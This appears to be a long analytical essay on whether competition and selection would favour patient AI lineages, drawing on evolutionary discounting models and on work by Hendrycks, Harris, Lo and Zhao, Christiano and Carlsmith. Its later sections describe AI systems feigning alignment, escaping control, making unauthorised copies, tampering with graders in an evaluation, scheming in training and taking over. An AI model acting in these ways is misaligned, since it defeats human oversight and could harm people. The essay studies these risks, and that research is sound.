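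In a milder case, 2% of a population die in an ordinary year and its size grows by 2%. About once a century, a disaster kills 86% of the population, which brings long-run growth to zero and the average death rate to 2.9%. Selection still favours a discount rate of 4%, the sum of the growth and death rates in ordinary years. The disasters kill the same share of patient and impatient people, so they don't change the advantage that having children early gives in ordinary years.

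This probably explains only part of the gap. Robson and Samuelson note that modern hunter-gatherer groups often grow by more than 2% a year. Adding 2% to their mortality rate gives a discount rate of 3 to 6%. Reaching 12% would require growth of at least 8% in ordinary years, far faster than human populations grow. High measured rates may also have causes unrelated to reproduction.

### What would change for software

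All of these models work even if animals never think about their descendants. Robson and Samuelson suppose that evolution gave people tastes for food, shelter and status because this was easier than making them calculate how each choice would affect reproduction. That fits Christiano's point that animals don't plan backwards from distant outcomes. He sees something similar in human organisations. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that want something else find it hard to expand as a means without compromising their values.

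Christiano's other obstacle, the poor copying of values, makes foresight even harder to evolve. Selection can act only on traits that pass reliably from one generation to the next, and a parent who pursued a distant goal with great skill could not pass on the goal or much of the skill.

Exact copying would remove the $\ln 2$ term that Rogers identified, because an exact copy carries all of its predecessor's goals. Hanson (1997) drew this conclusion early, in a mailing-list post titled *Evolved Preferences*. He expected the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction to win as people find ways to pass on information other than through sex, and he predicted a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians".

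But retraining brings back the discounting caused by imperfect inheritance. If a newly trained successor shares its predecessor's goals with probability $r$, and replacements come every $T$ years, then by Rogers's reasoning this adds $-\ln r/T$ to the discount rate. For humans, who pass on half their genes every 29 years, that is 2.4% a year. For an AI lineage with a 90% chance of passing on its goals at each yearly replacement, it is 10.5%. The lineage would need a chance of almost 98% to match the human figure, because replacement happens every year rather than every 29 years.

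Backups would reduce the risk of death if the risks to different copies are independent. A system that keeps copies at two sites, each with a 5% yearly risk of failure, and replaces any it loses at the end of the year, has only a 0.25% chance of losing both in the same year. The investment in the earlier example would then be worth 19 copies instead of seven, and waiting would beat making ten copies now. Backups don't help if a developer withdraws the model, or if a security flaw affects every copy.

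The advantage of reproducing early would remain and could become much larger. If the number of AI systems doubled every year, the growth term alone would be 69% a year, and a payoff ten years away would have to be 1,024 times as large to match one available now.

| Model | Favoured discount rate | Driving assumption | Effect of exact copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansson and Stuart | Population growth, from zero to a few per cent a year | Children are genetically identical to parents | None, since the model already assumes it |
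| Rogers | Growth plus ln 2 per generation, about 2% a year | A child carries half of a parent's genes | Rate falls to the growth rate |
| Robson and Samuelson, separate risks | Growth plus deaths | An animal that waits may die first | Backups can reduce the death term |
| Robson and Samuelson, shared risks | Growth plus deaths in ordinary years | Disasters strike everyone alike | Little, since backups share the risk |

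### Surviving the short run

The winners of selection can care about the distant future even when births have a high discount rate. An agent that wanted as many descendants as possible in the year 3000 would still copy itself early in a growing population, because the early copies would multiply. Animals needed an appetite for early rewards because they couldn't work out that reproducing early would leave them more descendants later.

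An exchange on the forum LessWrong concerns the same point. The user ryan_greenblatt argued that anything that mostly cares about long-run power can take whatever actions that power requires, and so should be able to compete with any rival. Another user objected that evolution often eliminates systems that optimise for long-run power, because they must first survive the short run, and what helps then often conflicts with what helps later. The objector gave the example of a human tribe, warning that some details were probably wrong. Ruthlessness may be the best way to rise to the top, they argued, but the tribe exists only because evolution strongly favoured being nice to one's companions. ryan_greenblatt replied by asking why a far-sighted system wouldn't look after its short-run survival as a means to its later goal.

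The reply works if the agent can tell what it has to do to survive the next round and can do it with as few resources as its rivals. In the tribe, it could be nice for as long as it needed the others. But an animal that simply likes company doesn't have to work this out, and companions may detect calculated niceness and prefer the real thing. Planning may also use up resources. If concern for the distant future lowers an agent's growth factor by 1% in every weekly round of copying, then after a year the agent is 59% of the size of a rival that started level with it. Without reserves, it may not last long enough to make up the loss. The goal also has to stay unchanged through all those rounds. ryan_greenblatt expects AI systems to keep their values stable much more easily than people could, which is plausible for exact copies but less so for newly trained successors.

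Even when all this holds, the reply shows only that far-sighted agents can keep up. ryan_greenblatt had claimed no more than that. Before the objection was raised, he had explained that systems that mostly care about long-run power won't be selected out, though others might persist too. If selection went on forever, the survivors would act as if they sought long-run power, but they might have other motives. For patient agents to pull ahead, there must also be investments that yield more than copying early and that short-sighted rivals pass up. In a population that doubles every year, such an investment has to return more than 100% a year. These investments should become much easier to find once growth slows, so selection for patience may be weakest during a boom in AI numbers and stronger after it.

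### When selection rewards speed

In Ramsey's model, a patient household keeps what it saves. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models interstellar colonisation on the opposite assumption. Colonists send small probes, called seeds, to stars and other "oases", where each colony grows for a while before launching seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. Given enough variety among the colonists and enough time, those at the frontier are the descendants of whoever advanced fastest, whatever the original settlers wanted.

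The number of a colony's seeds that survive to reach the next oasis is

$$G=\frac{R(s)}{C\,A}$$

where $R(s)$ is the resources the colony has after growing for a time $s$, $C$ is the cost of a seed, and $A$ is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. Frontier colonists travel as fast as they can, on average, while keeping $G$ at 1 or above. Hanson shows that at a stable frontier $G$ is exactly 1. If it were higher, some colonists could leave a little sooner or fly a little farther, accept the extra losses and still pull ahead. A colony rich enough to launch a million seeds would therefore expect to lose all but one of them. Competition turns everything the colony has built into speed.

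Hanson finds that these colonists have "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep up with the advancing frontier. They would wait a thousand years for a payoff that arrived at the front, but they discount anything that leaves them behind it. So they have a patient agent's discount rate of zero without the thrift that usually goes with it. They take the resources that support fast growth and leave the rest, which Hanson compares to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind hurry after the frontier instead of staying to build lasting civilisations.

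Some waiting helps even in this race. If a seed is equally likely to be destroyed at every point of its journey, frontier colonists wait to launch until growth at their oasis has started to slow. They still launch well before the oasis is fully developed, because otherwise someone else would take the oases ahead. AI systems might face a similar choice wherever they compete for things nobody has claimed yet, such as new customers or poorly secured computers. An owner whose claim is secure has no such reason to rush, so the outcome may depend as much on property rights as on patience.

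Hanson's result also assumes that technology doesn't change and that all colonists have the same preferences. He acknowledges that slower waves of colonists with different preferences could follow and use what the first wave left. A wave that set out from the same place at the same time but travelled half as fast would have reached one-eighth as much volume at any given moment. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), the mix of colonists who win depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

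With long enough jumps, there may not be enough generations for selection to have much effect. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers civilisations that send probes directly to distant galaxies. If each side can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources wins by sending faster probes to the same places. Leaving early can be a mistake. Over a billion light-years, at close to the speed of light, a probe that is faster by one part in a billion makes up for launching a year later. A group that spends that year increasing its probes' speed by more than this arrives first.

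## Models of competing AI lineages

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks gave the first full statement of the view that competition will shape the traits of AI systems, whatever their developers intend. Lo and Zhao cite an earlier warning, a 1991 essay in which Farmer and Belin argued that self-reproducing artificial life could evolve beyond human control. Hendrycks starts from three conditions that are enough for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three. Hendrycks argues that firms and armed forces will adopt whatever works best, and that a system that obeys the law only when it might get caught has more options than one that always obeys it. A system that a company's daily operations depend on is also more likely to be running a year later than one that is easy to switch off.

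The traits Hendrycks stresses include self-preservation and the pursuit of resources, which premise 3 attributes to patient systems, but not patience itself.

### Breeding or wild evolution

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute the inference that selection will make AI systems selfish. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. They compare AI development to the domestication of wolves into dogs, in which breeders chose which animals had offspring and often chose the docile ones. Developers could likewise select for obedience, even in a ruthless market, if their customers want obedient systems. Boudry and Friederich do accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's warning, that the danger could be grave if very capable AI systems went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

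In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. Boudry welcomes the distinction in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) but thinks AI is further from the ecosystem scenario than they suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security holes to make unauthorised copies. These experiments show that a system can leave its breeder's control, but an escaped copy would still need computing power that someone else pays for, and would have to keep that access long enough to reproduce. Rana and Singh add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*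 (2026) that regulators will find the distinction hard to use until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

Müller and his co-authors also argue that breeding itself can go wrong, because breeders of a complex AI system can test only its behavior and may miss rare failures. If a system does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing it, but at a million tasks a day the system would cause about 100 disasters a day. Goal horizons are similarly hard to test. A system with goals for the next century and one with goals for the next hour may give identical answers in a short test, in which case breeding would not select for or against patience.

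The word "selfish" is also open to objection. Hendrycks applies it to behaviour and doesn't require selfish intent. One of Hendrycks's own examples of evolution outside biology is the competition between web browsers, in which Chrome displaced Internet Explorer without having any motives. So a trait can spread without a motive behind it, as the habit of saving could. A defender of Hendrycks could reply that a system that is hard to switch off may do the same harm whatever the reason. They could add that habits suit familiar circumstances, while a motive also works in new ones, so a rapidly changing environment would favour systems with motives. That seems plausible, but it doesn't follow from the three conditions and needs a separate argument.

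### Deviations too small to detect

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a version of the worry about breeders who can observe only behaviour. In its economy, humans can cut off any machine's electricity but may be unable to read its software. Firms buy machines and choose how much electricity to give them. Each machine first builds up to $h$ copies of itself, where $h$ is a number in its software, and uses the rest of its output for consumer goods. In the efficient economy $h$ is 1, so every machine replaces itself exactly once. Then a copying error produces a few machines with a slightly higher $h$.

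If buyers can read the software, prices can keep greedy machines from spreading. Nobody pays for copies of them, so firms have no reason to give them enough electricity to multiply. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the greedy ones get as much electricity as the others and spread. The only stable outcome is then an economy in which machines make only more machines and no consumer goods.

The main theorem covers the cases in between. Suppose buyers can observe how many copies a machine made, with an error of at most $a$ in either direction. A normal machine can then produce a reading as high as $1+a$, so only a higher reading proves that a machine is greedy. Even if buyers destroy every copy made by a machine they catch, the greedy type multiplies in each generation by at least

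$$h\,G(1+a-h)$$

where $G(x)$ is the probability that the error is no greater than $x$. The second factor is therefore the chance of escaping detection. Ely and Szentes assume that errors close to the limit $a$ are vanishingly rare. This means that if $h$ is close enough to 1, the extra copies outweigh the risk of detection, however small $a$ is. So the efficient economy is never stable, and the only stable outcome is again the one without consumer goods.

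If the error is at most 0.1 machines and small errors are more likely than large ones (a triangular distribution), a machine that makes 1% too many copies gives itself away in 0.5% of generations, and its type grows by about 0.5% a generation. A machine that makes 2% too many gives itself away in 2% of generations, which cancels its advantage. A successful invader can therefore make only slightly too many copies, and its numbers double only about every 140 generations. Over that time, people might notice consumer goods becoming scarcer, even if they couldn't identify the machines responsible, but nobody in the model reacts to this.

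The theorem also depends on how the errors are distributed. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1% deviation in one generation out of twenty. They would destroy the copies each time, and the greedy type would shrink.

In an economy of machines that follow fixed rules for dividing their output, the rule that makes the most copies takes over. If the economy reinvests everything and consumes nothing, it looks like one whose owners have a discount rate of zero, even though the machines have no preferences about the future.

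### Lineages that design their successors

Machines in this economy only copy themselves. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models programs that design new ones. Each possible program is a node on an endless tree, and its branches lead to the successors it might design. The tree runs in one direction, because the number of possible programs is so large that a return to an earlier design is practically impossible. Humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, which is the program's fitness. They don't decide which successors the program proposes. The amount $y_n$ of program $n$ in the next generation is

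$$y_n(t+1)=\sum_m Q_{nm}\,f_m\,y_m(t)$$

where $f_m$ is the fitness of program $m$ and $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that program $m$ designs program $n$.

When offspring are exact copies of their parents, average fitness can never fall, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem, but this doesn't hold once offspring differ from their parents. Harris illustrates this with a biological effect called the survival of the flattest, which experiments on viruses have confirmed. In his example, the fitness landscape has two peaks, one twice as high as the other but much narrower. Offspring born on the narrow peak mostly land on its slopes, where they do badly. In Harris's formula with two traits, if the typical mutation is as wide as the narrow peak and a tenth as wide as the broad one, the growth factors of the populations on the narrow and broad peaks are in the ratio 0.76 to 0.90. By analogy,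 an AI lineage whose performance survives careless retraining could outgrow one with better performance that retraining easily ruins.

To measure long-run success, Harris starts with one unit of program $n$ and follows the total amount of its descendants, $Z_n(s)$, after $s$ generations. The lineage exponent is

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

A lineage's exponent is the average factor by which it multiplies in each generation. It is the ordinary average of the descendants' fitness within a generation, combined across generations by the geometric mean because growth compounds. If two competing lineages both have exponents, the one with the higher exponent takes over completely, whatever share it started with.

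Suppose two programs start with equal shares. The steady program has a fitness of 1.5 and always designs an exact copy of itself. The designer program starts with a fitness of 1.0, but its successors' fitness rises by 0.2 each generation until it reaches 1.8.

| Generation | Fitness of the steady lineage | Fitness of the designer's lineage | Designer's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 40% |
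| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 35% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 35% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 39% |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 52% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 91% |

The exponents are 1.5 and 1.8, so the designer's lineage wins although it is behind for seven generations. A program with high immediate fitness can also have a low exponent. If a program has a fitness of 4 but half of its successors fail completely, its lineage only doubles each generation, and it loses to a program with a fitness of 2.2 that copies itself perfectly.

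In Harris's equations, a small share never causes a lineage to disappear, but real developers discontinue whole families of models. A developer who judged by recent results might drop the designer's lineage after three generations.

The designer program wins because it designs good successors, whether or not it cares about them. Harris declines to attribute intentions to programs and treats the successors they propose as a mechanical result of their code. The model therefore shows selection for long-run success, which differs from selection for caring about the long run. A program that cared about the next thousand years but designed bad successors would disappear, while one that cared only about finishing its current task would win if that task was designing a successor and it did so well. Programs also cannot save. All the computing power a program earns goes to the next generation, so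 the model has no counterpart to the thrifty owner in the economic models.

### Locked copies

The basic model does not ensure that successors improve. Harris's simplest counterexample is a tree with a single branch, along which each program is less fit than the one before and fitness falls towards zero. To rule this out, Harris adds a condition called locking, which requires every program to have at least some fixed probability $\eta$ of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies like itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest level that any reachable program attains or approaches.

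When a very fit program appears, some of its copies are locked, so they keep its fitness permanently and multiply at that rate even if all its other successors fail. Less fit programs multiply more slowly and eventually make up a negligible share.

Under a weaker condition, where each program has only a probability $\eta$ of producing some successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can swing up and down forever. Harris can guarantee only that the population's long-run growth factor is at least $\eta$ times the highest reachable fitness. With $\eta=10\%$ and a highest fitness of 2, the guaranteed factor is 0.2, so the population could shrink by 80% in every generation. Locking can also fail if fitness has no upper limit, because a new program may be so fit that its descendants outnumber the whole reserve, and most of those descendants may be failures.

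Locking would satisfy premise 2, since an exact copy has the same goal horizon as the original. Under the theorem's conditions, nearly all programs end up as locked copies, which preserve whatever goals the fittest programs had. A fitter newcomer can still displace them, so those goals aren't permanently locked in.

Harris also considers what happens if humans allocate computing power partly to systems that deceive them. If capability and deception add separately to fitness and programs inherit them independently, selection under locking drives both to their highest reachable levels. The same proof would apply to patience if caring about the future added to fitness in the same way. If it reduced fitness, selection would drive it to its lowest level. Whether patience raises or lowers fitness depends on what humans reward, which is an input to the model.

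### Why a mixture grows fastest

Failures determine which behaviour wins in Lo and Zhao's model, but play little part in Harris's. Copies of an AI model share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable all of them, and humans do much of the work of restoring them. Each instance of an AI system can either spend a fraction $c$ of its resources on a service to humans, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or spend everything on its own replication. A lineage passes on $f$, the share of its instances that show aligned behaviour.

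In each generation, meaning one cycle of training and deployment, a shared failure happens with probability $p$. Humans then restore each aligned instance with probability $s$ and each self-directed instance with probability $1-s$. If humans provide no other rewards, the lineage's average growth rate is

$$p\ln\big[h_A+(1-s)h_H+f(2s-1)h_H\big]+(1-p)\ln\big[m(1-cf)\big]$$

where $h_H$ is the number of instances that each human restoration provides, $h_A$ is the number that the lineage can restore by itself per existing instance, and $m$ is the number of new instances that a self-directed instance produces in a normal generation. The logarithms are there because growth compounds, so one very bad generation can undo many good ones.

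Suppose $m$ is 2, the service uses 10% of an instance's resources, a failure happens in one generation out of twenty, and humans restore only aligned instances, one for one. A fully self-directed lineage has the most offspring on average, 1.9 per instance, but the first failure wipes it out. A fully aligned lineage grows by 80% in a normal generation and keeps its size in a failure. A lineage that divides its instances equally between the two behaviours grows by 90% in a normal generation and halves in a failure. After 20 generations with one failure, it is 40% larger than the fully aligned lineage.

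A mixture helps a lineage only if its instances act independently. If they all did the same thing in any one generation, the mixture would gain nothing. The assumption of independence is least convincing for identical copies of a model, which often respond to similar inputs in similar ways and so are the most likely to fail together.

### The two thresholds

With restoration as the only reward, the share of aligned instances that grows fastest is

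$$f^*=\frac{p}{c}-\frac{1-p}{2s-1}\left(1-s+\frac{h_A}{h_H}\right)$$

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. If humans restore instances at random ($s=1/2$), selection favours no alignment at all. The service may still help humans a great deal, and more prosperous humans may be able to support more AI systems, but a lineage that provides no service gets the same benefit for free.

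The share is above zero only if humans are accurate enough:

$$s>\frac{(1-p)\,c\,(1+h_A/h_H)+p}{(1-p)\,c+2p}$$

For the numbers above, they must be right more than 74% of the time, even if the AI systems cannot restore themselves. The other threshold limits how well the systems can restore themselves:

$$\frac{h_A}{h_H}<\frac{(2s-1)\,p}{(1-p)\,c}-(1-s)$$

With perfectly accurate humans, alignment disappears once a lineage's own capacity reaches 53% of that of humans. If failures happen only once in fifty generations, the thresholds become 86% and 20%. So greater reliability would remove much of the incentive to help humans.

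Lineages can cross the second threshold without becoming better at repairs. If humans have a fixed total capacity for restoration, each instance gets less of it as the AI population grows. Lo and Zhao show that if the population can keep growing without human help, alignment eventually disappears permanently.

A lineage can also invest in its own repairs, giving up some growth now to survive a later failure. This is the closest thing to saving in any of these models. Once such investment produces more restoration per unit of resources than service to humans does, selection favours dropping the service entirely. But the best amount to invest is never more than a fraction $p$ of the lineage's resources, or 5% in the example. If human help is unavailable, a lineage that invests nothing dies in the first failure. After 20 generations with one failure, a lineage that invests 20% is only 15% as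 large as one that invests 5%. Selection in the model therefore favours a particular amount of precaution, and a lineage that took much more out of concern for the future would lose.

### Slow selection and the end of controls

Chance can hide the effects of selection for a long time. The evenly mixed lineage gains an average of about 1.7% a generation on the fully aligned one, but the random timing of failures moves the ratio between them by much more than that. Lo and Zhao's analysis implies that the gain grows in proportion to the number of generations, while the typical random swing grows with its square root. The two are equal after about 95 generations. With two training cycles a year, someone who watched these lineages for 40 years could easily conclude that the fully aligned one was winning.

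Humans can also influence selection before failures occur, by allowing fewer copies of systems they judge to be self-directed. Suppose aligned behaviour reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to be aligned by 15%, and replicating outside human control by 20%. If evaluators misjudge one in ten of the systems that don't pretend or escape, genuinely aligned systems grow fastest only when the penalty removes between 12% and 56% of a penalised system's copies. Openly self-directed systems grow fastest if the penalty is lighter. If it is heavier, pretenders do, because they are never penalised, while aligned systems sometimes are by mistake.

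Lo and Zhao cite evidence that AI systems are capable of pretence and escape. In a capability evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, about 1,200 agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This evidence comes from a single evaluation, so it doesn't show that selection among lineages favours pretence or escape.

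When humans lift the penalties, the population moves towards whichever of the remaining types grows fastest without them. If humans also restore systems at random, the least aligned type comes to dominate. If alignment reduces growth by 5%, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value within 50 AI generations. The change can be much slower if humans continue to favour aligned systems when restoring systems. In three simulated populations, the average aligned share was at least 87% during the first 50 generations, although its long-run values were 48%, 38% and 20%. With two training cycles a year, these populations would take 300 to 1,100 years to approach their long-run mix.

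The same mathematics would apply if developers allowed only short-sighted systems to replicate and later lifted that restriction. Patient systems would then become a larger share of the population if some had survived and they grew faster than the short-sighted ones. If none had survived, selection alone could not bring them back, although a new training run might.

### The missing discount rate

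None of these models contains an explicit discount rate. Harris's programs differ in their fitness and in the successors they design. Ely and Szentes's machines differ in how many copies they make, and Lo and Zhao's lineages differ in how often they help humans and how much they invest in repairs. All three models start from behaviour and show which behaviour spreads. They can therefore support premise 4, that certain habits raise a type's influence share, but they don't test premise 3, because they don't address whether systems that care about later outcomes are the ones with those habits.

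A model that tested selection for patience directly would need lineages that inherit different discount rates and choose how to divide their resources among present performance, better successors and repairs. It would also need developers who see only the results and decide which lineages to copy. The biological models include an inherited discount rate, but nobody in them decides which animals reproduce.

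## What the patient survivors would value

If patient AI systems come to dominate, we can infer from their patience when the outcomes they care about will happen, but not what those outcomes are. Christiano made much the same point in a 2013 post as Shulman did with his example of the Locusts. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people has reason to gather resources first, as does a rival that wants to fill it with copies of itself, or to join with others to stop that rival. It can make people happy later. Any agent with a far-future goal has the same reasons to survive, grow and defend itself. Christiano inferred that once machines can plan in this way, natural selection should not favor some over others because of their values at all.

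Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) similarly argues that a very wide variety of goals would lead an AI to perform well in training if doing so helps it gain power later. Its good performance is therefore weak evidence of which goal it has.

If Christiano is right, selection for patience removes short-term goals and leaves the long-term ones in their original proportions to one another. Suppose systems with short-term goals hold 95% of all resources, systems that want a future full of flourishing people hold 4%, and systems that want a future full of paperclips hold 1%. Once the short-term systems have lost all their resources, the other two groups hold 80% and 20%. If the paperclip systems had started with 4% and the flourishing systems with 1%, the paperclip systems would end up with 80%.

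### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano (2019) stated the idea more precisely in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, for a contest between humans and unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that people did not intend. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. This influence must be flexible, so that its owner can decide later how to use it.

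The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

Christiano also lists ways the assumption could fail. It may be easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue goals whose success is easy to check, such as profit. Simple goals may be easier to coordinate around. Humans have to stay alive and work out what they want before they can spend their influence well, whereas an AI that wants paperclips already knows what it wants. Some values may also be easier to argue for, which helps their holders as long as humans still matter. Because the world is not zero-sum, an agent can also gain by threatening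 to destroy what others value.

Under any of these exceptions, selection could still distinguish between equally patient agents, favouring those whose goals are simple, easy to check and independent of any living creature. If human-friendly goals slowed growth by only half a percentage point a year, agents with those goals would go from holding half of all resources to holding 38% after a century. In a later talk, Carlsmith treats failures of this assumption as a deeper threat than wasteful conflict. Even if people had solved the technical alignment problem, values such as beauty or preventing suffering might lose to "locust-like" values that favour growth for its own sake.

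Differences in patience complicate matters further. Christiano suggested counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. An unaligned AI that cares more about the long term than people do would then have a one-time advantage, after which the two sides would compete as before. Wei Dai objected in a comment that people might, on reflection, wish they had given the future much more weight. Dai added that even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of the universe's potential value, and doubted that the loss would happen only once.

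That depends on whether people can bind their successors. Suppose humans and an AI start with equal wealth. The AI saves everything, and the humans put a tenth of their wealth into a fund for the far future. If later generations can't touch the fund, it stays at a tenth of the AI's wealth for as long as both earn the same return. But if each generation reopens the fund and leaves only a tenth of it invested, the ratio falls to a hundredth after the second generation and a thousandth after the third.

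People could delegate their saving to AI systems, but Dai argued that an AI that defers to its user's short-term preferences will repeat the user's mistakes, including a lack of foresight. Christiano replied that he used "short-term preferences" to mean what the user would want on reflection, such as acquiring flexible influence and staying in control of it. Such an AI could save patiently for an impatient user if the user let it.

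### From patience to altruism

In a 2013 post, Christiano argued that selection for patience was a reason for optimism. Most people's preferences are about what happens to them soon, and these would gradually lose influence. He expected the remaining long-term preferences to resemble people's stated moral views, with significant disagreement but a fairly narrow range of values after reflection. He guessed that a future shaped by a successful bargain among humanity's long-term interests might be ten times worse than his own ideal, but probably not a thousand times worse. He also thought that altruists would produce most of the future's value even if they held only 1% of the resources, since selfish owners have little reason to create large, happy populations. But he admitted that his impressions came mostly from academics and intellectuals.

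The inference from patience to altruism starts from humans, in whom the two tend to go together because a selfish person's interests mostly end with their life. The link is loose even in humans, since, as Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out, someone could consistently value 2,000 years of their own bliss twice as much as 1,000 years. An AI system that could run indefinitely might care only about itself and still be extremely patient. Christiano claimed that preferences about oneself would die off "at least for a narrow conception of personal identity", which would not cover a system that regarded all its future copies as itself.

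Forethought also considers whether great wealth would make owners altruistic, since spending more on themselves eventually adds little to their happiness. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion of that, or about 6%. This is weak evidence about a far richer world, but it gives little support to the idea that people become altruistic once they have enough.

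In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) breaks Christiano's argument into three premises and disputes each one. The premises are that people who care about the long term will have disproportionate influence, that their values are mostly good, and that the future will go well if such people shape it.

Against the second premise, Crawford points to fanatics, who may care intensely about the distant future and want something terrible. To explore how they might fare, Crawford uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

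$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of group $i$ in the population, $f_i$ is the rate at which its values spread, and $\bar f$ is the average rate across the population. A group's share grows whenever its values spread faster than average. In one example, people with long-term values that Christiano would endorse start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8, while everyone else spreads at 1. The first group's share peaks at just over 20%, when fanatics already make up about half the population, and falls back to roughly 1% by step 20.

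Crawford concedes that no fanatical movement is likely to keep such a lead forever. Fanatics recruit well in times of fear and crisis but less well in peaceful, prosperous ones. In another of Crawford's examples, the well-meaning group starts at 5% and spreads at a steady rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at 2 and otherwise spread at 0.8. The steady group eventually outnumbers the fanatics, even though one of the fanatical groups is spreading faster at every moment. So which group comes to dominate depends on long-run average rates, which Crawford thinks nobody has a principled way to estimate.

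Crawford objects to the first premise on the grounds that caring about the future can make people hesitate. Conscientious people who think on a vast scale know how badly a radical action could go wrong, and that they might later change their minds about what is valuable. By contrast, people with short-term goals may reshape institutions for their own benefit and alter the distant future without meaning to. This doesn't show that patient agents would accumulate less wealth, since saving is hardly radical. But it suggests that selection could favour certainty among patient agents. An AI with a fixed, simple goal would have fewer reasons to hold back than one still trying to work out what was right.

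The objection to the third premise is that people who cared about the long term might fail to give their AI systems the values they wanted, or might succeed and later regret the values they chose.

### A future that someone cares about

Hanson is more willing to accept whatever the patient survivors want. On Overcoming Bias, he calls the day when long-sighted actors become dominant one of the most important future dates, and urges people to hasten it. He expects fights over the direction of the future and accepts that coordination failures could lead to bad outcomes, but thinks that at least nobody would be neglecting the future any more. He thinks the biggest problem today is that people fail to take a long view, and so tolerate, for example, avoidable existential risks. If humans can't learn to think further ahead, he suggests freeing some organisations from tight human control and letting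 selection reward those that take long views. He is wary of powerful entities whose preferences conflict with those of living humans, but fears that ruling them out would mean neglecting the future forever.

Any agent with far-future goals would want to avoid a catastrophe that destroyed its own plans, but this would give it no reason to prevent one that killed only humans. A patient AI with the wrong goal can even be worse for humans than an AI that doesn't care about the far future. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the distant future would want all of the Earth's surface in 200 years, while one that only wanted to complete today's tasks would have no use for it.

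Competing AI systems might develop values that humans would recognise, for the same reason that humans developed them. Beren Millidge's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk, argues that friendship, kindness and anger at cheats evolved because groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who don't. Millidge lists several conditions for this to happen among AI systems, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, a memory of how others behaved, and an inability to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them. Values such as honesty are shortcuts for agents who can't do that calculation, so very capable systems might cooperate without having them.

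Patience usually makes cooperation easier, although Millidge worries that long time horizons could undermine it if immortal systems pursued narrow, conflicting goals. Suppose two agents each earn 3 per round by cooperating. If one cheats, it earns 5 once, and then both earn 1 in every later round. Neither gains by cheating if the discount factor is at least 0.5, a threshold any patient agent easily meets. The greater problem for humans is that cooperation also requires roughly equal power. AI systems could cooperate well with one another while gaining nothing from cooperating with people.

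Humans could survive even if the AI systems in control cared about them only very slightly. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the available resources. Keeping people alive only as uploads, which are copies of their minds running on computers, might take a trillionth. One exception is an AI that is effectively impatient and would lose much more than one part in a million if its plans were delayed by a month.

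By that standard, even a discount rate of 1% a year is impatient. If sparing humans delayed everything the AI valued by a month, the AI would lose about 830 parts in a million of that value. For the loss to be only one part in a million, its discount rate would have to be about 0.001% a year. A slightly kind AI is therefore more likely to spare humans after a takeover if it is patient, although, as Redwood Research notes, most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely in the first place.

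Competition could remove that benefit. If an AI's holdings double every year, a month's delay leaves it permanently about 6% smaller than a rival that didn't wait, however patient it is. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* guesses that most biological humans in such a world would die or die out within 10 to 80 years, even if AI progressed smoothly and superintelligence turned out somewhat nice. The exception would be if people had first achieved a global halt or extremely robust safeguards. It counts becoming an upload without clear consent as dying out.

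### The cost of care that cannot wait

Suppose two AI systems start with equal wealth, earn the same return and reinvest everything, except that one of them spends 1% of its wealth each year on human welfare. After a century, the spender has $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of its rival's wealth. If it postpones the spending until the competition is over, its wealth stays equal to its rival's throughout the competition.

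| Share of wealth spent on humans each year | Wealth relative to rival after 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |
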